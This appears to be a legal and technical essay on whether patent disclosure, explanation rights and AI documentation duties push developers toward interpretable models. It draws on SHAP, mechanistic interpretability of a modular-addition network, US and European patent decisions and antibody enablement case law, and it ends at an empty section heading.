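# Do Disclosure and Reproducibility Laws Push AI Developers Toward Interpretable Models?

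## What do disclosure laws ask for, and what makes a model interpretable?

Disclosure laws require people who build or use a technology to give others information about it. For artificial intelligence, these duties come from three main sources. Patent law requires inventors to teach the public how to make and use their inventions. Data-protection and consumer law lets people disadvantaged by an automated decision ask how it was made. Product-safety and banking rules require developers to keep records of a system's design and testing for regulators and auditors. All of these duties now apply to products whose makers often cannot explain how they work.

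The products in question are trained models, whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters learned from data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote by hand, as in ordinary software. Developers choose an architecture (the arrangement of arithmetic through which the inputs pass), a set of examples, and a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit the examples, but nobody picks the final values. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers only need to design the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the resulting mechanisms. A developer can therefore publish every parameter, giving readers a long list of numbers that a computer can run, without explaining how the model works.

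### What "interpretable" means

Seifi, Sukianto and colleagues (2025) note in *Complying with the EU AI Act* that neither "interpretability" nor "explainability" has a standard definition, and that some authors use the two words interchangeably. It matters a good deal for legal purposes which one a rule refers to.

An inherently interpretable model has a structure that lets a person follow how the inputs produce the output, without a second model to explain the first. Examples include a short list of if-then rules and a small decision tree. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a spectrum from models so sparse that a reader can see how all the variables act together to models with one light restriction, such as a monotonic constraint. A monotonic constraint makes the output move in only one direction as a given input rises. Rudin's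 main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules based only on age and the number of past crimes predicts re-arrest about as accurately.

A post-hoc explanation leaves the opaque model in place and accounts for its output afterwards, by a separate method. The standard example is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP credits each input with a share of one particular output. Suppose a lender's model puts the average applicant's risk of default at 10% and one applicant's at 30%, and looks only at income and missed payments. Knowing this applicant's income alone would move the prediction from 10 to 14. Knowing the missed payments alone would move it from 10 to 22, and knowing both takes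 it to 30. Income is thus worth 4 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second; missed payments are worth 12 or 16. SHAP averages over the possible orders, which gives income 6 points and missed payments 14. In general, for a model *f* with *M* inputs,

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \dots + \phi_M$$

where φ₀ is the baseline (here 10) and each other φ is one input's share. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the credit meets three conditions: the shares and the baseline add up to the output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input never loses credit when a change to the model makes its contribution larger.

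These shares depend only on what goes into the model and what comes out. Two models that compute differently but give the same output for every input get the same SHAP values. The exact calculation is also hard with many inputs, so practical versions estimate the shares, often by assuming that the inputs are independent, which income and missed payments usually aren't.

Rudin objects that such explanations are not faithful to what the model actually computed. A perfectly faithful explanation would equal the model, making the model unnecessary. An approximation can also reach the right outputs by the wrong route. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that its model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history in the data. The objection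 seems strongest against stand-in models like ProPublica's. Exact SHAP values correctly measure something narrower, how far each input moved a particular prediction, but they mislead when read as an account of how the model works.

Mechanistic interpretability studies those workings directly, by trying to identify the computations inside a trained neural network that produce its behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues describe this as reverse engineering, in which researchers split the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. They count knowledge of a mechanism as understanding if it lets someone predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical end, such as controlling it. The field has succeeded on some very small networks but is still a long way from this standard for large models. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability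 Can Be Actionable*, report growing concern that much of the research has had no practical effect.

### Rebuilding a network without understanding it

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network to add numbers modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 plus 50 gives 37. The network is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models, and its dimensions imply a little over 200,000 parameters. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 passes. At first it memorised those pairs and failed on the others, but after about 10,000 passes it began to answer nearly all of the others correctly. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, ran the public copy of the network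 and found that it gets every pair right.

The code is also public. A training run like this sets the parameters' starting values and selects training pairs at random. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, fixes both. A student with the code, the data and the seed can therefore retrain the network on the same software and hardware and expect the same 200,000 numbers.

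PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), the documentation of a widely used machine-learning library, warns that identical seeds may give different results on different platforms or software releases. Computers round off as they add, so the order of the additions changes the last digits, and different hardware adds in different orders. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) describes a training framework whose developers expect bit-for-bit identical results in the same environment, but only statistically similar ones on other hardware. Exact repetition is achievable within a fixed set-up. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports training small medical-image models twice and confirming, by comparing a checksum of all the parameters, that the copies matched. *OPEN-1B* (2026) extends this to a language model by fixing the order of the training data,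 so that an auditor can replay steps of a cluster's training run on a single consumer-grade device.

The student has a perfect copy of the network and could show any auditor that the published recipe produces the published model, but still doesn't know why the network answers 37. Its makers didn't know either until they analyzed its internal workings.

What they found was trigonometry. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle, at five different frequencies. For frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes the angle 2π*ka*/113. It then combines the sines and cosines of the two angles, using the identities taught in school, to get the sine and cosine of their sum. Finally it scores each candidate answer *c* by adding up, over the five frequencies,

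$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

Each cosine reaches its maximum when *c* is the right answer. For wrong answers the five waves fall out of step and largely cancel.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. This is mechanistic understanding in the strict sense, meaning tested knowledge of how the internal computations produce the behaviour, although even here it is approximate. Fuentes and colleagues measured how much one internal step distorts small changes to its input, on a scale where the ideal multiplication would score 0 and a random operation typically about 1. The trained network's median scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.45.

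Understanding how a model works does not make it reproducible either. Someone who knows the trigonometric method could write a program that adds modulo 113, but could not derive these particular parameters from it. Training with a different seed may also produce a network that reaches the same answers by a different method. Fuentes and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Zhong and colleagues that changes in starting values and training settings can produce qualitatively different algorithms for this same task.

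### Five things a law can demand

A legislator who wants "transparency" about a trained model might be asking for any of five things. For the adding network they would look like this:

1. A description of behaviour. The developer states that the network adds two numbers modulo 113 and reports its accuracy. Together with an account of the purpose and the data, this is a surface description, which leaves out how the model computes its answers.
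2. A recipe for rebuilding the model: the code, training pairs, settings and seed.
3. The model itself, meaning the 200,000 parameters in a form that runs.
4. Reasons for one decision. Why 37? SHAP would give about half the credit to the 100 and half to the 50, because neither number alone carries any information about the answer. That is correct, and it explains almost nothing.
5. An account of the internal mechanism, which here means the circles and cosines, with the experiments that support them.

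A later item on the list does not necessarily include the earlier ones. Someone who has a model's parameters can test its behaviour at will but cannot recover the training data or the seed by reading them. A company can give reasons for a decision while keeping the model secret. None of the first four items provides the fifth, though the second and third give outsiders something to investigate. Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods need direct access to a model's parameters and internal activity.

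For an inherently interpretable model, one disclosure covers several of these items. Publishing the three rules that predict re-arrest discloses both the model and its mechanism, and readers can see from the rules why the model made any single prediction.

### Who owes what to whom

In patent law, an applicant must disclose the invention to the public, and a patent office checks the disclosure before granting exclusive rights. The US calls this requirement enablement. Under *The Enablement Requirement*, a chapter of the USPTO's manual for patent examiners, an application must allow a person skilled in the field to make and use the invention without undue experimentation. Examiners weigh factors such as the breadth of the claim, the predictability of the field and the presence of working examples. The application does not have to show how to make a perfected commercial product. Europe's counterpart,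 sufficiency of disclosure, is in Article 83 of the European Patent Convention. Of the five items, these rules mostly require a recipe, and how far an inventor must also understand the invention is a question for patent doctrine.

Explanation rights require the organisation behind a decision to explain it to the person affected. The Court of Justice of the European Union summarised one such case in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit standing too low. EU data-protection law entitles such a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm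 is not enough. If the organisation claims trade secrecy, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Under the EU's AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*, people seriously affected by certain high-risk AI decisions may also ask the deployer, the organisation using the system, to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Both rights belong chiefly under the fourth item.

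Documentation and audit duties require developers to give information to a regulator, an auditor or an internal reviewer, and the public may never see it. Under the AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must compile the technical documentation listed in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, including the system's purpose, its "general logic", the main design choices, the origin of the training data, the test results and the measures that help users interpret outputs. Most of this describes how the system behaves, and some of it describes how it was built. The duty is not yet in force. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

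### When a duty favours interpretability

A developer can comply with any of these duties by keeping an opaque model and describing it from the outside, with test reports and post-hoc explanations. It can instead build an inherently interpretable model, or pay for research into the opaque model's internals. A duty pushes toward interpretability only if one of these last two options costs less than the first, including the cost of any lost accuracy or sales, and only if the developer would not have chosen that option without the duty.

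A rule that requires a lender to report its model's accuracy is about equally easy to meet whether or not the model is interpretable, so it doesn't favor either kind. A rule that requires proof that a higher income never raises an applicant's predicted risk does push the lender toward a model with a monotonic constraint on income, which satisfies the rule by construction. A lender with an unconstrained model has to search for violations and may well find some.

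Researchers disagree about how much accuracy developers lose by choosing an interpretable model. Lundberg and Lee write that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret, which creates a tension between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin calls the general trade-off a myth. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin found that algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset, and that being able to interpret the results led to larger gains because it exposed errors in the data. That evidence comes from tables of meaningful, named features, which is the kind of data lenders and courts mostly have, so we can infer little from it about models that write text or code. Even when an interpretable model is equally accurate, a company may have reason not to choose it because, as Rudin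 also points out, there is no obvious way to make money from a model made of three rules that anybody can copy.

Post-hoc explanation is already an established response to transparency requirements. Seifi and colleagues, who are partly based at the chipmaker Infineon, built a system that recognises hand gestures by radar and presented it as aligned with the AI Act's transparency requirements. They added explanation methods to address the opacity of black-box models, and reported that the system correctly characterised 97.5% of the gestures it had flagged as abnormal. Their application falls outside the Act's high-risk categories, so they were not adding these methods to meet its strict duties.

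## Must an inventor understand a trained model to patent it?

US courts have long held that an inventor does not have to know why an invention works. In the Driven-Well Cases (1887), the Supreme Court upheld a patent on a well made by driving a tube into the ground until it reached water. It did not matter to the Court whether the inventor had never known the scientific principle or had known it and left it out, as long as other people could reproduce the well from the patent. In Diamond Rubber (1911), a case about carriage tyres, the Court added that a patentee may be "baldly empirical" and see nothing beyond the experiments and their result. The Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, called the rule axiomatic in Fromson (1983), a dispute over printing plates.

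The usual argument for this rule is that it gets inventions published early. Inventors often learn that something works years before anyone learns why. Bayer's US patent on aspirin dates from 1900, but pharmacologists did not work out how the drug acts until 1971. An inventor who had to supply the explanation first would either wait or keep the process secret, and outsiders would have less to study in the meantime. US law favours early filing so strongly that applicants need not have built the invention, according to the USPTO's manual. Nobody had built a light amplifier, now called a laser, when Gould applied for a patent on one, and the Federal Circuit held that this alone was no reason to refuse it. But a patent can teach people to repeat a result that nobody understands, so the legal scholar Sean Seymore has argued for encouraging mechanistic disclosure, an account of how and why the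 invention works.

Trained models fit the old rule fairly closely. The student who retrained the adding network without knowing why it answered 37 had everything the Supreme Court required of the man with the well.

### What the US tests measure

A patent's claims are the sentences that define what its owner can stop others from doing, and examiners test enablement against them. Examiners decide whether the experimentation needed is undue by using eight factors that the Federal Circuit listed in *In re Wands* (1988). The factors are the breadth of the claims, the nature of the invention, the state of existing technology, the level of skill in the field, the field's predictability, the guidance the inventor gives, any working examples, and the quantity of experimentation needed.

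The inventor's own understanding isn't on the list, but it could still help by making results more predictable, since someone who knows why a method works can often tell which variations will also work. That matters most for broad claims because, as the Supreme Court put it in *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), "the more one claims, the more one must enable."

Two details in the USPTO's manual make the test easier for machine-learning inventions to meet than it might seem. Complex experimentation is not necessarily undue if people in the field typically do it, and machine-learning engineers routinely try several architectures and settings before one works. Examiners also cannot reject an application solely because it lacks a working example, although they may count the absence against it, especially in an unpredictable field.

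A separate requirement, written description, is that the application show the inventor had the claimed invention when filing. Suppose an applicant describes a model that predicts wear in steel furnaces and later adds a claim covering its use in glass furnaces. The new claim could be enabled, since a skilled engineer might easily adapt the model. It would still fail for lack of written description if nothing in the original application showed that the inventor had thought of glass.

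In a March 2026 article, the law firm Sterne Kessler asks how inventors can show that they possess an invention whose internal workings even they cannot understand. In the three appeals the firm discusses, the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the USPTO's internal tribunal, has not taken the view that inventors must understand a model to possess it.

### *Kirti*, *Allen* and *Lev*

The applicants in *Ex parte Kirti* (May 2021) claimed a model trained on a subset of users to determine whether users belong to a particular group. The examiner objected that they had not supplied the machine-learning algorithm. The Board reversed the examiner, finding that the applicants had disclosed the type of model, the training method, the training inputs and the desired outputs. A skilled person could choose any suitable model, such as "a neural network or a linear regression", because the methods for training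 both were well known.

The Board treated those two examples as interchangeable for the purposes of written description, although they are at opposite ends of the range of interpretability. A linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so a person can check one that has a handful of meaningful inputs with a calculator. People can rarely check a neural network in any similar way.

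*Ex parte Allen* (December 2021) reached the opposite result. The applicants claimed a method of reading patients' medical data, compiling a list of their medications and using a scoring rubric to decide which entries to remove. They did not disclose how to generate, weight or compare the scores. They wrote that the weights might come from an expert or from machine learning, "or the like". The Board held that they had described a desired result without explaining how to achieve it. Sterne Kessler reconciles the two decisions by distinguishing conventional techniques from new ones. Disclosing inputs, outputs and a general method may be enough for a conventional technique, but an applicant who claims a new computation has to disclose the computation itself.

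In *Ex parte Lev* (June 2024), an enablement case, the applicants claimed a way of detecting anomalies in data with generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fake examples and another tries to tell them from real ones. They argued that they only needed to explain the new part, how the invention manipulated the data, because the networks were familiar technology. The Board accepted that the field was mature (a Google Scholar search returned more than 10,000 results) and that its practitioners were highly skilled, but it still upheld the examiner's rejection. The application contained no working example and described the task as "extremely complex", and the examiner had listed 18 missing items. These included loss functions (the formulas that measure error during training), pseudocode, the layout of the architecture, parameters or weights, unlabelled data, and an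 analysis of convergence and stability (whether training settles reliably on a good result).

The Board upheld the rejection as a whole, which does not make each of the 18 items on the examiner's list compulsory, though Sterne Kessler treats the list as a checklist for future applicants. The firm also reads the decision as a refusal to let applicants present AI components as a "black box". In this case the black box was a gap in the instructions for building the invention, and none of the six items above would have required the applicants to explain what the networks had learned to compute.

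These decisions have little legal weight. A Board decision binds later panels only if the USPTO designates it as precedential, and it does not appear to have designated any of the three. A Federal Circuit ruling would carry far more weight, but the court does not seem to have decided yet how much a patent must disclose about a trained model. Its best-known machine-learning decision, *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), concerned eligibility, the separate question of what kinds of things a patent can cover. The court held that merely applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data is not eligible. The more conventional applicants say their machine learning is, the less they need to disclose under *Kirti*, but the harder it is to show eligibility under *Recentive*.

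### How Europe applies Article 83

Under Article 83 of the European Patent Convention, an applicant must disclose the invention clearly and completely enough for a skilled person to carry it out. The Boards of Appeal of the European Patent Office (EPO), which review the office's decisions, have been stricter with machine-learning applicants than the US Board was in *Kirti*.

In *T 0161/18* (2020), an EPO Board of Appeal considered a patent application for determining cardiac output, the volume of blood the heart pumps per minute. The applicant proposed to measure blood pressure away from the heart, use a neural network to convert the reading into the equivalent pressure in the aorta, and calculate cardiac output from that. According to the Board, the applicant disclosed only that the training data should cover patients of different ages, sexes, body types and states of health. The Board held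 that nobody could repeat the training because the applicant had not identified suitable input data or disclosed even one suitable dataset.

The decision is a weak basis for a general rule. The Board raised the objection itself, and the applicant never answered it. According to *The misunderstood classic*, a commentary by the patent firm Maucher Jenkins, the application did specify the training data, as pairs of blood-pressure signals from the periphery and the aorta, and described the type of network and the training method. The USPTO granted the parallel US patent without finding any enablement problem.

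A second part of the decision bears more directly on what happens inside the model. To show that the invention was not obvious, the applicant argued that the network took account of resonance in the arteries between the heart and the point of measurement. The Board was not convinced. It said that neither the claim nor the description gave any details of the training, so it had no grounds to believe that the network had adapted to this task at all. Maucher Jenkins object that this set too high a standard, since the internal values of a neural network generally mean nothing to a human reader. That objection would be strong if the Board had asked where in the network the resonance was represented, but its stated reason was the lack of training details.

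The furnace-lining case, the EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 1669/21* (2024), contains the fullest discussion of whether an inventor needs to know the underlying relationships. The patent covered a method of predicting how fast the heat-resistant lining of a vessel for molten metal wears away. A "computational model" would calculate the wear from data the user collected on the lining, the production runs and the process. A competitor, Vesuvius, opposed the patent, and the EPO revoked it. On appeal, the owner argued that the point of machine learning is that the model learns to predict without anyone knowing the causes, and that a research programme would be necessary only to work out those causes.

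The Board replied that the owner had to teach people how to get a working model, whether or not working out the causes would take even more effort, and had not done so. The patent did not specify the network's arrangement, the mathematics of its nodes or the learning method. Its input categories, such as "metallurgical parameters", each covered many possible measurements, and it gave no guidance on which to choose or how to record a temperature that changes during a run.

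The training data was also a problem, because the owner proposed to use records from a steelworks' normal operation, and steelworks try to keep their processes constant. A model trained on such records might learn chance correlations between small fluctuations and wear, and the owner did not explain how to prevent this.

In their summary, the EPO Boards of Appeal said the owner had not provided a reproducible example with specific inputs, a specific output, a particular model and a training method, or some reason to think that it would work. They criticised the owner for offering little more than the general idea of a machine-learning "black box" that links inputs to outputs without knowledge of the exact relationships. Although this sounds like a demand for understanding when read out of context, the relationships in question were those between furnace conditions and wear, and nobody in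 the case asked how a trained network would compute its answer.

That patent was unusually vague, mentioning a neural network only in one unclear sub-claim. In the waste-pit decision, the EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 0048/24* (2025), by contrast, machine learning was the stated subject of the invention, and the owner could show that one version worked. Ebara had patented a device that trains a model on images of waste awaiting incineration and then estimates "a value representing composition" from new images. The EPO's opposition division had upheld the patent against a challenge by Hitachi Zosen Inova. During the appeal, Ebara submitted a detailed example of a model that sorted waste into three levels of calorific value, including the training statistics and the model's accuracy.

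The Board agreed that the example showed one way of carrying out the invention, but the details were not in the patent. The claim also covered much more than the example, including a flammability index in steps of 1% and, potentially, the detection of objects that should not enter the incinerator. The patent gave no guidance on which combinations of data and model to try first. The Board revoked the patent on 13 November 2025.

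The Board also refused to derive general criteria from the earlier cases, and said its own reasoning set none either. It saw no reason to treat machine learning differently from other fields. It suggested that clearly defined inputs and outputs might sometimes let a skilled person work out what kind of model to build. An applicant with a narrow claim might therefore satisfy Article 83 while disclosing little about the model itself.

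### The 2026 Guidelines, and China

The EPO's Guidelines are instructions to examiners and not law, as Reddie & Grose's *EPO examiners now raising insufficiency objections to AI inventions* points out, but applicants can expect examiners to follow them. In March 2024 the EPO added wording to section F-III, 3, which Todd and Hall (2024) quote in *Why US companies should encourage close collaboration*. Under that wording, a disclosure may be insufficient if the applicant describes the mathematical methods and training datasets in too little detail "to reproduce the technical effect over the whole range claimed".

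The EPO (2026) set the current edition of its Guidelines to take effect on 1 April 2026. According to *2026 EPO Guidelines* (Williams, 2026), the new text of F-III, 3 requires that a skilled person who follows the application's teaching be able to repeat the stated results. An added example specifies that the application must make it "credible" that the invention can achieve a purpose or technical effect stated in the claim.

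An inventor who understood the model's mechanism could presumably use that knowledge to make an effect credible. But another passage of the 2024 Guidelines, which Todd and Hall also quote, accepts "explanations, mathematical proof, experimental data or the like" as support for a technical effect. For a trained model, test results would normally be the easiest of these to produce.

Applicants generally don't have to disclose their training dataset either. Under the EPO's *Common practice as regards the examination of computer-implemented inventions and artificial intelligence* (2023), a voluntary agreement among European patent offices, they may need to disclose only the characteristics of the data that produce the technical effect.

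China's approach is similar. Its patent office was one of five that issued a joint statement in 2018, reproduced in Hagel's *T 0161/18 brings to the fore the requirement of disclosing training data*. Under that statement, an applicant can meet the requirement by, for example, disclosing how the model was trained and providing the training data. An applicant whose contribution lies in the algorithm must disclose the algorithm. In trial guidelines of December 2024, and again in examination guidelines that took effect in January 2026, the Chinese office asked applicants who build or train a model to describe its necessary modules, layers and connections, and the training steps and parameters. Applicants who apply a model to a particular field must also show that the inputs are actually related to the output. This last requirement is about relationships in the world outside the model, much like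 the European Board's concern about steelworks data.

### Recipe or mechanism?

The table sorts the main items that examiners and boards found missing by the kind of disclosure each one concerns.

| Missing item | Case | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable training data | Cardiac output, furnace linings, *Lev* | Recipe |
| Type of model, architecture | Furnace linings, waste pit, *Lev* | Recipe |
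| Learning method, loss functions, pseudocode | Furnace linings, *Lev* | Recipe |
| Which measurements or image data to feed in | Furnace linings, waste pit | Recipe |
| Parameters or weights | *Lev* | The model itself |
| Convergence and stability of training | *Lev* | Evidence that the recipe works |
| Accuracy achieved | Waste pit | Behaviour |
| How to generate, weight and compare scores | *Allen* | Recipe and mechanism together |
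| Relationships that a hand-built formula should express | Furnace linings | Recipe and mechanism together |

Most of this is recipe, though a less detailed one than a student would need to copy the adding network exactly. Patent offices do not ask for the random seed, and usually not for the original data or code. Another engineer has to be able to obtain the claimed effect, but may use completely different parameters. Sterne Kessler raised the concern that training the same code twice on the same data can produce two different models. That variation does not harm the patent if both models do what the claim requires.

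The last two rows of the table differ from the others. In *Allen*, the scoring rubric was the new part of the invention, and to explain how to build it, the applicants would have had to explain how it reached a score. Part of the furnace case was similar. The EPO Boards of Appeal read the claim broadly enough to cover an ordinary formula with coefficients fitted to data. That version failed at once because the patent gave no example of such a formula and no hint of the relationships to put in it. For the neural-network version, the Board asked about architecture, inputs and training.

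Patent law sometimes requires applicants to disclose a mechanism, but mainly when they designed it by hand. An applicant who invents a new transparent scoring rule has to publish the rule, where competitors can read it. An applicant who gets the same scores from a conventional neural network may be able to publish only the training set-up. If the disclosure rules influence the choice of model at all, they seem to favour the opaque one slightly. The effect is probably small, since few firms are likely to choose an architecture with Article 83 in mind. The opaque model's advantage also depends on the applicant describing the training properly. The applicants in *Allen* had mentioned machine learning as one possible source of the weights, but that was not enough.

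Some European cases require applicants to know more than a recipe for training a model, but less than how the trained model works. Ortlieb, Kampmann and Maidl, in *Shedding light on the black box*, discuss a Google application (T 1425/21) for training a small model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Google had not indicated how to influence the fidelity of the copy, which architectures suited which source models, or what accuracy to expect. Ortlieb and colleagues conclude that where an effect depends on particular control variables, the applicant must indicate at least roughly what they are and how to adjust them. This requires some insight into the training process, but an engineer could get it from trial runs with different settings, without looking inside the finished model.

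### How much applicants actually disclose

Large-sample figures on how often applicants describe their architecture or training data are hard to find, and appeal decisions are a poor substitute because they over-represent bad applications. In the six European decisions that Ortlieb and colleagues review, the missing details include training examples and sample parameter values. One applicant made a more basic omission, claiming a network that assessed the similarity of two vehicle trajectories but giving it only one as input.

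There is better evidence that patents with thin disclosures have passed examination. Hagel, commenting on the cardiac-output decision, wrote that EPO examiners outside chemistry and pharmaceuticals generally paid little attention to Article 83, so patents were sometimes granted with no relevant disclosure of a critical component. The furnace and waste-pit patents fit that description. The EPO granted both without a reproducible example, and both were revoked only after another company opposed them. Examiners now object to insufficient disclosure more often. But for patents already granted, a vague description of the model is mostly a risk when the patent is valuable enough for someone to challenge.

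## Does a patent applicant gain anything by explaining why an invention works?

An applicant who wants to protect one trained model and its close variants gains little by explaining why it works, since a working recipe is enough. An explanation could matter more to someone who claims a whole class of models, most of which nobody has built. No court seems to have decided such a case. The best guide is a dispute over antibodies. As with trained models, scientists can find antibodies that work by making and testing many of them, but often can't tell from the design alone which will work.

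### Every antibody that does the job

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023) concerned drugs that lower LDL cholesterol, the kind that can lead to heart attacks. Receptors help the body remove this cholesterol, but a protein called PCSK9 destroys them. Amgen and Sanofi each developed an antibody, a protein that attaches to a particular target, to keep PCSK9 away from the receptors. Each company patented its antibody, identifying it by its sequence of amino acids, the units that make up a protein.

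In 2014 Amgen obtained two further patents covering every antibody that attaches to certain amino acids in PCSK9's "sweet spot" (15 of the protein's 692 amino acids) and blocks PCSK9 from binding to the receptors. The patents named no particular antibody. Amgen then sued Sanofi.

Amgen had disclosed the sequences of 26 such antibodies. The class contained at least millions of candidates, and Amgen offered two methods for finding the rest. Under the "roadmap", scientists would generate a range of antibodies and test which ones attach to PCSK9, then which of those attach to the sweet spot, and then which of those stop PCSK9 from binding to the receptors. Under "conservative substitution", they would take an antibody known to work, replace some of its amino acids with similar ones, and test whether it still worked.

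The Court unanimously held the claims invalid. It called the two methods "research assignments" because anyone following them would be repeating Amgen's own trial and error. It borrowed an analogy from a group of law professors, in which an inventor finds 26 combinations that open a lock with 100 tumblers, each with 20 positions, then claims every combination that opens it and tells the public to try settings at random. Such a lock has about 10¹³⁰ settings.

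The Court also used an 1895 case about light bulbs to describe what might have saved a claim this broad. Sawyer and Man had made a filament from carbonised paper and claimed every fibrous or textile material. Most of those materials failed, and Edison needed long experimentation to find a bamboo that worked. The Court said the broad claim might have stood if Sawyer and Man had disclosed a quality common to these materials that made them suitable for lighting. Likewise, a few examples may be enough for a modern patent if the applicant also discloses "some general quality" that runs through the class and fits it for its purpose.

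Knowing the mechanism behind an invention means knowing which property makes it work, so other people can look for that property in a new candidate before they build it. A working example alone doesn't identify the property. Edison's bamboo worked as a lamp filament because its fibres ran more nearly parallel than those of other woods. An inventor who had known that in advance could have told the public which materials to try.

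To support a broader claim, an explanation has to separate the members of a class that work from the candidates that don't. Amgen knew that its antibodies lowered cholesterol by blocking PCSK9, and had written this into the claim. But nobody could explain which sequences would block PCSK9. Amgen's own expert testified that scientists did not fully understand how an antibody's sequence produces its three-dimensional shape.

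The Federal Circuit applied the same reasoning later in 2023 in *Baxalta v. Genentech*, a haemophilia case in which the patent disclosed eleven antibodies. As IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Axes Antibody Claims for Hemophilia Treatment Under Amgen* (2023) reports, the court objected that Baxalta had disclosed no "common structural (or other) feature" that would let scientists predict which antibodies would work. Haug Partners suggests in *Baxalta's Antibody Patent Held Invalid Under Amgen's Enablement Standard* that a finding that replacing one specific amino acid with another always produces the desired function might qualify. A chemist could discover such a rule by trial and error without learning why it holds. The courts seem to require predictability, which an applicant can achieve with or without understanding why the invention works.

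An applicant may not need a sorting rule if everything in the class works. In April 2026 the Federal Circuit reversed a ruling against Teva, which had claimed the use of a class of antibodies to treat headache. According to Morgan Lewis' *Federal Circuit Breathes New Life into Methods Claiming Use of an Antibody* (2026), the court held that a reasonable jury could have found every member of the class effective. The court distinguished Amgen's case because Teva claimed only a use of the antibodies. Cooley's *What Teva v. Eli Lilly Means for Written Description and Enablement* (2026) notes that Teva had already lost its related claims to the antibodies themselves.

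### Trial courts and scientific theory

Some older evidence suggests that judges give credit for theory. Light (2003), in *Broadening the Scope of Biotechnology Inventions by Disclosing a Scientific Theory*, examined six biotechnology cases in US district courts in which the patentee had shown that the invention worked in a few instances and claimed many more. Light concluded that disclosing a scientific theory widens what a patent enables if the theory makes results more predictable or reduces the experimentation needed.

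The three patentees with a useful theory did well at trial. Amgen, for instance, had produced a hormone in two kinds of mammalian cell but claimed every kind. It argued that mammalian cells make and process proteins in the same way, and the court accepted this as fact because Amgen's opponent offered no competing theory.

The other three did badly. Plant Genetic Systems had genetically modified plants from one of the two main groups of flowering plants but claimed both. It admitted that one of its techniques was a "complete black box", and the court counted the lack of any theory against the company. Enzo had tested a method of suppressing genes on three genes in a bacterium but claimed all genes in all organisms. It had a theory, but the theory was too general to predict which cells would respond, and Enzo's own expert described the technology as "witchcraft". In the last case, neither side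 could say which altered versions of a gene would keep their biological activity, and the court relied on this in ruling against the patentee.

Six cases chosen by one commentator can't show how often this happens. A field with a good theory probably also has more predictable results, so the patentees with theories might have won anyway. Two of the three successes also look weaker now. Johns Hopkins won a claim to all antibodies against a particular target, which is close to what the Supreme Court later refused Amgen. Genentech claimed a process using a whole family of enzymes, but the explanation of their shared mechanism came largely from outside literature. The Federal Circuit reversed the decision in Genentech's favor, holding that published knowledge cannot replace a basic disclosure in the patent.

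### Seymore's proposal

In *Patenting the Unexplained*, Seymore (2019) proposes a two-tier system that would turn this occasional advantage into a deliberate incentive. An inventor who teaches how to make and use an invention would still get a patent, as under present law. An inventor who chooses to also disclose how and why the invention works could use the mechanism to justify broader claims.

Seymore illustrates this with a hypothetical inventor who cures stomach ulcers with penicillin without knowing why it works. The inventor files three claims, which cover treating ulcers with any beta-lactam antibiotic (a class of thousands of compounds), with any penam (a smaller group within that class), and with penicillin alone. Without a known mechanism, only the penicillin claim is enabled. Suppose the inventor then finds that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, is involved and that penicillin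 kills it by disrupting how it builds its cell wall. Chemists now have a reason to expect other penams to work, so the penam claim may succeed, and perhaps part of the beta-lactam claim.

The actual history of ulcer treatment shows why Seymore keeps the second tier optional. As with aspirin, the explanation came decades after the treatment. Doctors first reported treating ulcers successfully with penicillin in 1951, but scientists did not agree that the bacterium was a cause until 1994.

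Seymore concedes other difficulties. Research into a drug's mechanism may reveal that the drug is unsafe, which could reduce the patent's value or endanger regulatory approval. Inventors also fear that courts will read an explanation as limiting the claims, although Light had assured them that courts would not. The proposed mechanism may also be wrong. Seymore would leave honest mistakes to the existing procedure for correcting patents, but would refuse a patent, or make it unenforceable, if its owner had made up a mechanism to win broader claims.

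With trained models, deliberate fraud is probably a smaller problem than honest mistakes. A researcher can believe a plausible but wrong explanation of what a network computes, and an examiner has no practical way to check it. Light's reading of the cases suggests a partial solution, which is to judge a theory by whether its predictions hold rather than whether every detail is correct.

### Why test results usually win in Europe

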